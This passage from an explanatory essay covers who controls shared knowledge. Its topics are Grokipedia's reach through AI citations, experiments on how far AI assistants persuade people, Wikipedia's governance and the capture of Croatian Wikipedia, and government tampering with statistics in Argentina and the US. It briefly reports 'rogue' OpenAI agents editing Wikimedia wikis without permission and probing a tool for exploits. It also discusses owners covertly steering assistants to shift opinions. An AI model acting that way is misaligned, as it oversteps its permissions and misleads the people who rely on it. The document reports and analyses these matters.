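Grokipedia reaches people who never visit it, because AI systems cite it in their answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the web analytics firm Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 such citations, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. A user who has deliberately avoided Musk's products can still get an error from Grokipedia through these answers, and during the stoppage of 2026 nobody could get the error corrected at its source.

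Its direct readership is harder to judge. Similarweb, another analytics firm, estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026. At that rate, the whole site would have had about 60 million visits since launch, but its own counter recorded more than 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama alone. The counter may include automated visits.

### How far a steered assistant can move opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI models can change people's political views when instructed to argue for a position. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Compared with a control group, Grok 3 raised agreement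 by about 9 points, and the most persuasive version of GPT-4o raised it by almost 12.

The methods that increased persuasion most were ones an owner controls. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, which takes one line in a prompt, raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Training for persuasion could raise it further, by up to 51%. In the most effective training method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised one small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of some far larger models. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear, never added more than 1 point.

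Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. This may be because a model pressed for more facts runs out of true ones, so the result doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. But an owner who trains an assistant to be persuasive may also make it say more false things, even without intending to.

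Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. If conversation is also more persuasive than longer texts, Musk has more influence over opinion through Grok than through Grokipedia, although readers may trust an encyclopedia more than a chatbot.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems, including Grok 4.20, with skilled human persuaders. They paid the people to argue by text for positions on ten British policy issues, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. They compared every persuasive effect with that of a chat on a neutral subject.

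| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters vanished when it was limited to human speed and length. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

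### From persuasion to capture

These experiments show that a company could use an assistant to change opinions on a chosen subject, but not that any company has captured a public. The volunteers had agreed to talk, and the model had one aim and no opponent in the conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36% and 42% of the change. If Grok 3's effect fades at the same rate, its 9-point effect would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. A change that size could still decide a close vote if it happened to enough people, but in ordinary life they would also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots.

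Evidence of capture would have to show that an owner's steering changed what many users believed, and that they kept believing it after seeing those other sources. The reports on Grok's incidents describe what it wrote, and Koch and Posztos measured what Grokipedia contains, but neither measured what readers came to believe. The May replies were probably too strange to convince many people, and users discovered the February order within about a week of Grok 3's release.

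But people know about these incidents because they were easy to spot. If xAI or any other company fine-tuned a model to give accurate facts that mainly supported one side, there would be no odd line in the prompt and no sudden change of subject. To detect this, outsiders would have to repeatedly ask several companies' models the same questions and look for facts that one of them regularly left out.

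## Wikipedia: a reference work run by its editors

Much of Grokipedia started as a copy of Wikipedia, but nobody at Wikipedia holds all the powers that Musk's company has over Grokipedia. Volunteers write and correct the articles, while a charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers and raises the money. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) reports more than 66 million articles in 342 languages and an average of 508 million views a day over the past decade. Each language edition largely governs itself, so readers depend on the volunteers who run the edition in their language.

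### Who can do what

| Control right | Who holds it on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Edit | Almost anyone, though some disputed pages accept only experienced editors |
| Delete | Administrators, whom other editors elect and who can also block people from editing |
| Host | The Wikimedia Foundation |
| Fund | Mostly individual donors, plus companies that pay for a data service |
| Appoint staff | Editors choose the administrators, and the Foundation hires its own employees |
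| Grant access | Everyone reads for free, unless a government blocks the site |
| Permit copying | The licence gives this right to anyone who credits the source and keeps the same terms |

Two rules limit what editors may write. The verifiability rule requires a reliable published source for each claim, so that readers can check it. The neutrality rule requires an article to give each significant view as much weight as reliable sources give it. Wikipedia therefore inherits any blind spot that scholars and newspapers share, and editors gain considerable influence by deciding which sources count as reliable.

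The right to copy is meant as a last resort. If the Foundation or the administrators ruined Wikipedia, anyone could take the whole text and start again elsewhere.

### One disputed sentence

In November 2025, Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" opened by stating as fact that Israel was intentionally and systematically destroying the Palestinian people in Gaza. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, thought this broke its neutrality rule. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how Wales tried to change the article.

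An editor who wants different wording can usually just rewrite the sentence. The page's revision history keeps the old version, along with the time of the change and the account that made it, so readers can compare the two versions and another editor can restore the original. Editors who keep undoing each other's changes risk a block, so they are supposed to argue on the talk page, a public discussion page attached to the article.

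Wales went straight to the talk page and suggested saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had both used and rejected the term "genocide". One editor replied, "Show your homework and argue your position," and added that Wales was "just an editor". He has no special editorial powers, and the people he was addressing had already spent a lot of time weighing the evidence.

When a talk page reaches deadlock, editors can invite others to comment and ask someone uninvolved to judge where the consensus lies. The last stage is the Arbitration Committee, a panel that editors elect. It can ban people from a subject or from the whole site for their conduct, but it does not decide what an article should say. So neither Wales nor the arbitrators could simply order editors to change the sentence. This stops a founder from imposing his views, but it also lets a determined majority keep wording that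 many outsiders consider biased. Someone who reads only the article may never learn how much its editors disagreed.

### How a small group captured Croatian Wikipedia

These procedures work only if enough independent editors use them. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators slanted Croatian Wikipedia towards the far right. One example is its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascists who ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' low death tolls as much weight as historians' estimates.

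To find out how the group took over, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), mostly editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across many editions. The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and their successors promoted people they knew. For a time, one successor was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another coordinated with allies in private chats and installed friends as administrators. He also installed two "checkusers", who can see technical data that help reveal whether one person runs several accounts. One of these checkusers eventually fabricated such data.

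The group could now edit, delete, appoint and investigate. Its members undid the changes of people who objected, then blocked or banned them, which left fewer people to object the next time. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Foundation describing the group as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) identifies the leader as an administrator called Kubura. An editor who took part in the case against Kubura said he had an "army of socks", meaning false accounts that can make one person appear to be many.

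Serbian Wikipedia was about the same age and faced similar threats, but it seems to have largely avoided capture. One of its founders made people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. Anyone trying to take over would have had to deal with many others who had the same powers. Kharazian and colleagues think this early openness and a preference for formal rules over personal ties protected the Serbian edition.

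That is plausible, but they compared only one edition that was captured with one that was not, and relied on what people remembered years later. Handing out powers after a month could also help an organised group take over if it arrived first. Serbian Wikipedia also had a nationalist bias. An early version of its article on the Srebrenica massacre played down the killings.

### Why the right to copy did not help

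Anyone could have copied Croatian Wikipedia and started again, and readers already had an alternative in the Serbo-Croatian edition, which Croatian speakers can also understand. The Croatian edition had split from it in 2003. The Serbo-Croatian edition had 457,000 articles, more than twice as many as the Croatian one, and people who were tired of nationalist disputes elsewhere had joined it.

But Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia averaged only 40 active editors a month, compared with 181 on Croatian Wikipedia. One Croatian editor told Kharazian and colleagues that it was "invisible" to most of the country's internet users. Search engines put the national editions first, and few people call their language Serbo-Croatian. "Invisible" is an exaggeration, because about 2 million devices visited it each month, half as many as visited the Croatian edition. But those figures don't show how many of the visitors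 lived in Croatia.

A copy of the articles does not come with the name, the search ranking or the editors. Readers also have to know they need another version, and the article on Jasenovac gave them little reason to think so.

### What ended the capture

Smallbones dates editors' complaints to about 2007 and press reports to 2010. The group lost control only when volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects intervened. In November 2020 they banned Kubura from every project after a public discussion on Meta-Wiki, a site for matters that affect several editions. Many of the other administrators lost their positions too. The Record credits the Foundation with banning Kubura after an investigation, but the expert the Foundation hired did not start work until February 2021, after the ban.

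He called the case "project capture" in his report, which the Foundation published that June without naming him. He recommended that the Croatian community rebuild its local governance, choose its administrators jointly with the related editions and consider rejoining the Serbo-Croatian edition. He warned that banned administrators could return under new names. He also concluded that Meta-Wiki's complaints system had failed and that editors had no adequate alternative. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

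The Foundation hosted Croatian Wikipedia and could have removed the group sooner. It rarely overrules editors, which protects them from its interference but in this case left readers with a slanted encyclopedia for about a decade. If it intervened more often, it might remove the next such group faster, but anyone who gained influence over the Foundation could then distort every edition.

### The charge of left-wing bias

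English Wikipedia has far too many editors for a clique like Kubura's to take over easily. Its critics argue instead that most of its active editors lean the same way. The best-known critic is Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger, who left in 2002. In his Nine Theses of 2025, he called for Wikipedia to end decisions by "consensus", lists of banned sources and indefinite blocks. He also wanted it to allow competing articles on the same subject, let the public rate articles, set up an elected legislature and reveal the real names of its most powerful editors.

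His complaint about sources is serious because the neutrality rule weighs views by how much reliable sources support them. If editors wrongly rejected conservative outlets, they would also give conservative views less space, even while following the neutrality rule exactly. Competing articles would give those views more room, but readers would then have to choose between rival accounts, which Goldman's novice finds hard.

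In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on US politics from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. They looked for phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress tend to use. Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats, but the gap narrowed with more revisions, and the two encyclopaedias hardly differed in bias per word. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) found that Wikipedia's articles were somewhat more negative about right-of-centre public figures than left-of-centre ones.

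Neither method can separate bias from accurate reporting, since a neutral article about a politician convicted of fraud will still sound negative. Together with the studies that found Wikipedia neutral overall but less so on politics, their results suggest a modest left-wing lean in political articles. They are no reason to distrust Wikipedia on subjects like the boiling point of water.

Wales defends giving sources different weights, and told CNN that a peer-reviewed medical paper counts for more on Wikipedia than a tabloid claim. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that editors rate political news outlets fairly. He also concedes that some articles fail the neutrality rule, and called the Gaza article among the worst he had seen in a long time.

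### The ban on Larry Sanger

Sanger returned to Wikipedia in autumn 2025 and proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group of editors who would bring in more viewpoints, mostly right-leaning ones. While editors debated whether to approve it, he posted a link to the discussion to his 91,000 followers on X, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Wikipedia's rules forbid such "canvassing", which can fill a discussion with people who came to support one side.

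Editors banned Sanger on 22 June 2026. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) quotes the closing note, which recorded general agreement that he had canvassed and was not there to build an encyclopedia. Many editors also feared that he was encouraging people to reveal the identities of anonymous editors. Some participants wanted a narrower penalty, such as keeping him out of policy discussions, but no alternative reached consensus. Ban discussions are supposed to stay open for at least 72 hours. One administrator banned Sanger before then, and another reinstated the ban about ten hours later, once the 72 hours had passed.

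Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* argues that Sanger's project was allowed but his methods broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, said they had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier. Dariusz Jemielniak, a former trustee of the Foundation, said in DT Next's *Editing ban* that Sanger "wasn't editing, he just started to boss around".

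Sanger replied that a mob had convicted him without formal charges or any separation between prosecutor and judge. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he blamed a small clique of anonymous administrators. An editor who commented on the article by Bri and colleagues thought other editors had banned Sanger for what they feared he might do.

The people who took over Croatian Wikipedia coordinated their positions outside the site, so a rule against outside recruiting has an obvious purpose. But Sanger recruited in public, while the Croatian administrators plotted in private chats. Those administrators, too, used bans to get rid of their critics. The English editors publicly recorded their reasons and the lighter penalties they considered, which makes it easier for outsiders to judge the ban. Sanger is still right that the people he was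 criticising took part in deciding his case, and an independent panel would have been more convincing.

### Pressure on editors

In April 2025 the top federal prosecutor in Washington, Ed Martin, questioned the Foundation's tax exemption. Losing it could discourage donors. That August, Republicans leading a House committee inquiry asked the Foundation for records that could identify editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. Wilmot counts the Trump administration among the governments that have attacked the site.

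Belarusian police detained Mark Bernstein, a prominent editor of Russian-language Wikipedia, in March 2022, after a Telegram channel published his personal details. Naming powerful editors, as Sanger proposes, would make them more accountable to readers but also easier to arrest. Governments can also put pressure on the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. In October 2024 the Delhi High Court made the Foundation take down an English Wikipedia article about a lawsuit against the Foundation. India's Supreme Court overturned the order in May 2025.

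AI has added to the editors' workload, because a chatbot can produce a page in seconds and a volunteer may need an hour to check its references. 404 Media reported that AI translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. It also reported that Wikipedia had banned AI-generated content because complaints about it were overwhelming editors.

By October 2026, all Wikipedia editions had a tool that warns editors when they paste text that probably came from one of five chatbots, according to a Wikimedia Foundation (2026) bulletin. The tool also marks the edit for others to review, but it works only in the visual editor, and editors could presumably avoid it by retyping the text. In an earlier bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported that "rogue" OpenAI agents had edited its wikis without permission, generated heavy traffic and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking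 tool.

### Fewer human readers

People increasingly get Wikipedia's information from chatbots and search summaries without visiting the site. Nearly 90% of its visitors used to arrive through Google searches, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *ขอแนะนำร่างแผนประจำปีงบประมาณ 2026-2027 ของมูลนิธิวิกิมีเดีย* (2026), the Thai version of its draft annual plan. The Foundation considers the decline in this traffic structural. Fewer visits may mean fewer new editors and donors, so AI companies could be weakening a source they rely on, much as the models of knowledge collapse describe.

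The size of the fall is uncertain. The Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026) reports a drop of about 8% in human page views over several months of 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. The Foundation had just improved its bot detection after an unusual surge of traffic, mostly from Brazil, much of which turned out to come from bots disguised as people. If the 2024 figures for human views included similar bots, the real fall was smaller than 8%.

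The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) says human readership is still declining but no longer gives an annual figure. The Foundation introduced another detection method in June 2026 and cannot apply it to data more than 90 days old, because it regularly discards detailed logs so that no one can trace what people read. As a result, it cannot measure how many readers it has lost.

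AI summaries probably explain only part of the decline. University of Washington researchers estimated that Google's AI-written summaries reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Google disputes the measure. The Foundation also points to social media and video, where many people now look for information. Its surveys show that trust in Wikipedia has stayed fairly stable.

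### Selling data to AI companies

Human visits are falling while bot visits are growing. TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access* notes that bots generate at least 65% of the Foundation's most resource-intensive traffic, but a smaller share of page views. In an Associated Press interview carried by LexisNexis, Wales said he was happy for AI models to train on Wikipedia but that their makers should pay their share of the costs.

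Some do so through Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that the Foundation announced in 2021. The articles are free to copy, but customers pay for fast, high-volume access to them with contractual guarantees. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) names Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise Financial Report* (2026) gives Enterprise's revenue as $13.1 million for the year to June 2026, up 58%, from 16 paying customers. That was 5.3% of the Foundation's revenue, which implies a total of about $247 million. Enterprise made a profit of $7.4 million, so losing every customer would have cost the Foundation about 3% of its revenue if Enterprise's expenses had ended too. The Foundation could survive that, and the contracts give customers no say over articles,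 because volunteers write them.

The Foundation's dependence on Enterprise could grow, though. If Enterprise revenue kept rising by 58% a year and other income stayed flat, it would supply about a quarter of the total within four years. The Foundation's target is lower, at $18.5 million in annual contracts for 2026–27. Falling donations would raise Enterprise's share even if the service stopped growing. The Foundation may also have to take positions on matters that affect its customers. In autumn 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) announced that it had filed a brief in a copyright case involving OpenAI and Microsoft.

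*Mining the commons* compares the deals to enclosure, the fencing-off of shared land for private gain. The comparison works better for bulk access than for the text itself, where it fails because anyone may still copy the text. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) says it now blocks or slows billions of automated requests a day that break its rules, to keep the site fast for readers and editors. A large company can pay for faster access, while a small rival or an independent researcher may have to keep to the limits.

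Google has more influence over Wikipedia through the readers it sends than through the money it pays. Its payments make up at most a few percent of the Foundation's income, but the readers it sends include many of the people who might become Wikipedia's next editors and donors.

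## Official statistics and government records

Wikipedia's editors can report a country's population or inflation rate, but they usually rely on a government to measure it. A government can require people to answer its questions and can afford to ask everyone. US law requires residents to answer the census, and the 2020 count cost about $14 billion. Employers also have to file records for unemployment insurance, which give the government a nearly complete count of jobs.

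Governments have strong reasons to interfere with official statistics, because news about jobs, prices and poverty affects elections. They also have the means, since they often fund the statistics office, appoint its head and run its website.

### Protections for statistical offices

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) is the international standard. The UN's Statistical Commission first adopted its ten principles in 1994. Under these principles, statistical agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds, explain those methods, release results impartially and use individual answers only for statistics. Agencies may also comment publicly when someone misuses their figures. The principles do not bind governments, so protection has to come from national law and custom.

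Many statistical offices announce their publication dates months ahead, which makes it hard for a minister to hold back bad news until after an election. Published methods let outsiders repeat a calculation. Confidentiality laws encourage people to answer surveys honestly, and a US official who leaks identifiable answers can face up to five years in prison. A fixed term should let the head of an office outlast a hostile minister, but only if nobody can dismiss her early. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the president can remove her before it ends.

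### How Argentina falsified its inflation rate

Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, lost its independence in about a year. In February 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of commerce, tried to obtain price data that the law kept confidential, according to a timeline in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016). The government also pressed INDEC to change its methods, for example to count a product's controlled price even in shops that didn't have it in stock.

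When this failed to bring inflation down far enough, the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the team that calculated the consumer price index, in early 2007 and replaced her with Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri. Officially reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC stopped publishing several detailed price series and announced changes to its methods but never disclosed what they were. Its employees told the public what had happened and began holding monthly protests.

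The employees' account was good evidence that someone was tampering with the index, but it could not show how much the tampering changed the figures. Working from the United States, Cavallo (2013) measured the gap between official figures and online prices in *Online and Official Price Indexes*. His software visited supermarket websites in five Latin American countries every day from October 2007 to March 2011 and recorded the price of every product. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, then combined the categories using official weights where he could. He compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods.

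| Country | Average annual inflation, online prices | Average annual inflation, official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The Argentine result was convincing because online prices tracked official inflation in Brazil and Colombia, which showed that the method worked even with one supermarket per country. Cavallo then tested other explanations for the gap in Argentina. The gap remained when he used a second supermarket, when he counted only products under price controls, and when he copied INDEC's basket of basic foods. That basket rose by 91% online and 31% in the official figures.

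The official inflation rate rose and fell at the right times but by too little. Cavallo could almost reproduce it by taking a third of the online inflation rate. He inferred that, instead of altering thousands of individual prices, someone was altering the final totals, which only a handful of people saw. His inference is plausible, but the match cannot show who altered the figures or how.

Over the three and a half years, online supermarket prices at least doubled while the official index rose by 35%. Someone whose wage rose with the official index would have been able to buy about a third less at the supermarket by the end. Cavallo also estimated that 25.9% of Argentines were poor. The official figure was only 9.9% because INDEC used its falsified food prices to decide who counted as poor.

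### Fines, censure and repair

Private economists in Argentina published their own estimates, which averaged about 10 percentage points above the official rate. In February 2011 Moreno demanded their methods, and most refused. The next month the government fined some of them 500,000 pesos each. A judge rejected the fines in May, but that September the government threatened economists with criminal prosecution if they kept publishing. Opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, published an average of the private estimates each month instead. Provincial governments were easier to silence because they depended on federal money, and Cavallo reported that seven had announced they would stop publishing their own figures.

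Members of the International Monetary Fund must supply it with accurate data, and in July 2011 it found Argentina in breach of this duty. On 1 February 2013 the IMF formally censured Argentina and gave it until that September to correct its price and GDP data (IMF, 2013). A new price index, introduced in January 2014, at first matched the private estimates but diverged from them within months. In April 2014 the government stopped publishing the official poverty rate.

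Repairs began after the opposition won the presidency in 2015. INDEC's new director, Jorge Todesca, described the office as "scorched earth" and suspended the price index while his staff rebuilt it. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016, after concluding that the new index met international standards (IMF, 2016). The censure probably added to the pressure on the old government to stop falsifying the figures, but only a change of government ended it.

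The courts have been even slower. A trial court gave Moreno and Paglieri suspended three-year sentences for abuse of authority and for destroying or disabling public records. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that the case might have expired (Cappiello, 2026, *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno*). The same court has since refused to let the prosecutor appeal to the Supreme Court (La Nación, *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*), so the trial court must now decide whether too much time has passed.

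### Whether Argentines believed the figures

Argentina's government controlled the inflation index but seems to have had little control over what people believed about inflation. In household surveys, Argentines' expectations soon moved from the official rate towards the private estimates.

Cavallo and two colleagues modelled how a sensible person might use a figure she knows to be biased. If π₀ is her earlier belief about inflation, u an unofficial estimate, o′ the official figure and b₀ the bias she thinks it contains, her new belief is

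$$\pi_1=(1-\omega_1-\omega_2)\,\pi_0+\omega_1 u+\omega_2(o'-b_0)$$

The weights ω₁ and ω₂ depend on how precise a person thinks each source is. If she believes the government subtracts 10 percentage points from the true figure, she reads an official 10% as 20%.

To test this, the researchers surveyed 3,138 Argentines online in December 2012. They told most of them that inflation was 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial indicator, and then asked for their own estimates. Respondents reacted to official figures but treated an official 10% much like an unofficial 20%, as the model predicts. Cavallo and colleagues concluded that people can learn from biased statistics when they pay attention and have alternatives.

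The participants were richer and better educated than most Argentines, and only 24% had voted for President Cristina Kirchner, compared with 54% of voters nationally. People who trusted the government may have discounted its figures less. Inflation is also unusually easy to judge, because everyone who shops sees some prices. Nobody can judge the national poverty rate or the effect of a vaccine that way, so false figures on those subjects would be harder to correct for.

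### An old shopping basket

Argentina's inflation figures are in dispute again, for a different reason. INDEC planned to introduce a new index in February 2026, weighted by a 2017–18 survey of household spending. The existing weights date from 2004 and give less importance to services. Days before the launch, INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned, and the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the change until the fall in inflation was secure.

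Caputo said the new index would give practically the same result. Officials also argued that switching while inflation was falling would lead to political speculation about whether the fall was real, as MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) reports. Critics replied that the prices of electricity, gas, water and transport had risen faster than those of food and clothing, so the old weights made inflation look lower. El País' *Renuncia el jefe de estadísticas de Argentina por las trabas de Milei* (2026) says the decision recalled the manipulation of 2007 to 2015. The government's spokesman later conceded that the index needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was approaching, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*.

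The comparison with 2007 goes too far. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports that the consultancy Qualy applied the postponed weights and estimated that prices had risen 344.3% since December 2023, 15.5 points more than the official figure. That puts the price level less than 4% higher. Under the earlier falsification, the online index was nearly 50% above the official one after three and a half years. INDEC's weights are also public, which allowed Qualy to make its estimate. But the government still chose when to change the method based on how the result would look, which the UN's second principle is supposed to prevent.

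### Pages removed from US government websites

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two sexes and stop promoting what he called "gender ideology". Nine days later the government's personnel office gave agencies until the end of the month to remove web pages that promoted it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration took down pages and data on subjects that included HIV and the health of teenagers. Other agencies also removed material.

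The administration said it was removing ideology from government websites. Doctors for America, a group of physicians, sued, arguing that its members used the pages to treat patients and that agencies had withdrawn them without the notice or reasons the law requires. On 11 February a federal judge, John Bates, temporarily ordered the health agencies to restore the pages named in the case, and in July he ruled that the removals had been unlawful. Some restored pages carried a notice saying the administration rejected their content. In September 2025 the health department settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to restore more than 100 pages and datasets.

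Courts could order this because the agencies still had the material. Volunteers had also saved copies of many pages, but to use one, a doctor had to know it existed and trust that it was complete.

### The jobs figures and the dismissed commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the report (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). White House officials said that such large revisions had damaged confidence in the data and that the Bureau needed new leadership. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He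 pointed out that career staff produce the estimates without the commissioner's involvement.

Revisions to the monthly jobs figures are a normal result of publishing quickly. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics asks roughly 120,000 employers and government agencies how many people are on their payrolls, and many reply late. The Bureau publishes an estimate from the first replies, then updates it in each of the next two months. Once a year it corrects its totals against unemployment-insurance records, which cover nearly all jobs.

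Small errors in the job count look large because news coverage focuses on the monthly change. The United States had about 160 million jobs on employers' payrolls, so a revision of 258,000 altered the total by about 0.16%. But the total usually changes by far less than a million jobs in a month, so an error of that size can erase most of the month's gain. The Bureau could avoid most revisions by waiting for late replies, but then everyone would learn about a downturn months later.

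The August 2025 revision was larger than usual, so Trump's officials had reason to ask what caused it. The Bureau attributed it to late replies and recalculated seasonal adjustments, and replacing the commissioner would not change either of these.

Trump's first choice to succeed McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticised the Bureau, but the White House later withdrew his name. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who joined the Bureau in 2015. Mutikani thought his appointment might ease concerns about trust. McEntarfer's dismissal could still affect the Bureau's work in ways that are hard for outsiders to see, for example if staff become reluctant to propose a change of method that would produce less favourable figures.

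### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

In November 2025 the CDC rewrote a web page that had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency now called that statement "not an evidence-based claim," saying studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change. The CDC kept the old heading but added an asterisk and a note citing an agreement with a senator to keep it.

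The administration argued that the old wording was too certain, since most studies had examined one vaccine or ingredient, and that health authorities had ignored studies suggesting a link. Critics answered that no study can rule out every possible effect, so by this standard the CDC could never call anything safe. Large studies can put an upper limit on how big an effect might be. One followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025), a hostile commentary, described the change as the predictable result of putting an opponent of vaccines in charge of the health department.

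The critics have the better argument about evidence. The new wording is hard to disprove because it only leaves a possibility open. But a parent is likely to take it as a warning, and no one had to alter any data to produce that effect.

Other CDC documents have direct legal consequences. In January 2026 the agency cut the vaccinations it recommended for children from 16 to 10. That March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the cut. He also suspended the appointments of 13 of the 15 members Kennedy had chosen for the vaccine advisory committee, and all of that committee's votes. Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) notes that the ruling kept all previously recommended vaccinations in the federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. The ruling did not concern the page on autism.

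Americans can get vaccine advice elsewhere, including from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a doctors' association that was a plaintiff in the case. In a March 2026 poll that Reason cites, 77% trusted the association, while about four in ten were confident that Kennedy was giving the public trustworthy information. But the association cannot decide what the government's programmes cover, so people may still depend on an official list after they stop believing it.

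### What an outsider can detect

A government can falsify a series, stop collecting it or withdraw it from view, and outsiders need different evidence in each case.

| Action | Example | How an outsider can detect it | How others can recover the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying | INDEC's price index from 2007 | Independent measurements, conflicts with other official figures, or reports from staff | By using the original data, or estimates made at the time |
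| Ceasing to collect | No US unemployment rate for October 2025 | A gap in the release calendar | Usually only by rough estimates |
| Withdrawing | CDC pages in January 2025 | Dead links and comparison with saved copies | By restoring any complete copy |

Falsification is the hardest to detect, and a small falsification may go unnoticed. In Venezuela, where online prices broadly tracked the official index, the two still differed by about 2 percentage points a year. If INDEC had understated Argentina's inflation by only 2 points, Cavallo's method could not have distinguished that from an ordinary mismatch between one supermarket and a whole economy. The actual gap was nearly 12 points. Saved copies and tamper-evident logs would not have helped much, because they can only reveal changes made after publication, and these figures were false from the start.

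Comparing a government's figures with one another can reveal a false one. In late 2012 Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, put consumer-price inflation at about 10%, but its broader measure of prices across the economy, the GDP deflator, was rising by about 20%. The two had moved closely together before 2007. The government could not have reported a 10% rise in the deflator without also claiming that the economy had grown by an implausible 15% or more in a year.

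Independent measurement can also stop. The website Inflación Verdadera, where Cavallo published his daily figures, stopped producing an Argentine index in February 2018, after INDEC had recovered. If a later government falsified the official series again, someone would have to start collecting prices before anyone could measure the gap between the official figures and actual inflation.

When data collection stops, the gap is easy to notice but often permanent. The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 prevented interviewers from conducting October's household survey, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics decided that it could not reliably collect the answers later. Nobody intended that gap, but in September 2025 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its annual report on households that struggle to afford food, calling it redundant, costly and politicised. Critics noted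 that Congress had just cut food aid, so the report would have ended when people most needed it to judge the effects. Other surveys still cover hunger, but a survey with different questions cannot continue the report's series, which went back to the 1990s.

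## The Internet Archive: one charity keeping the web's past

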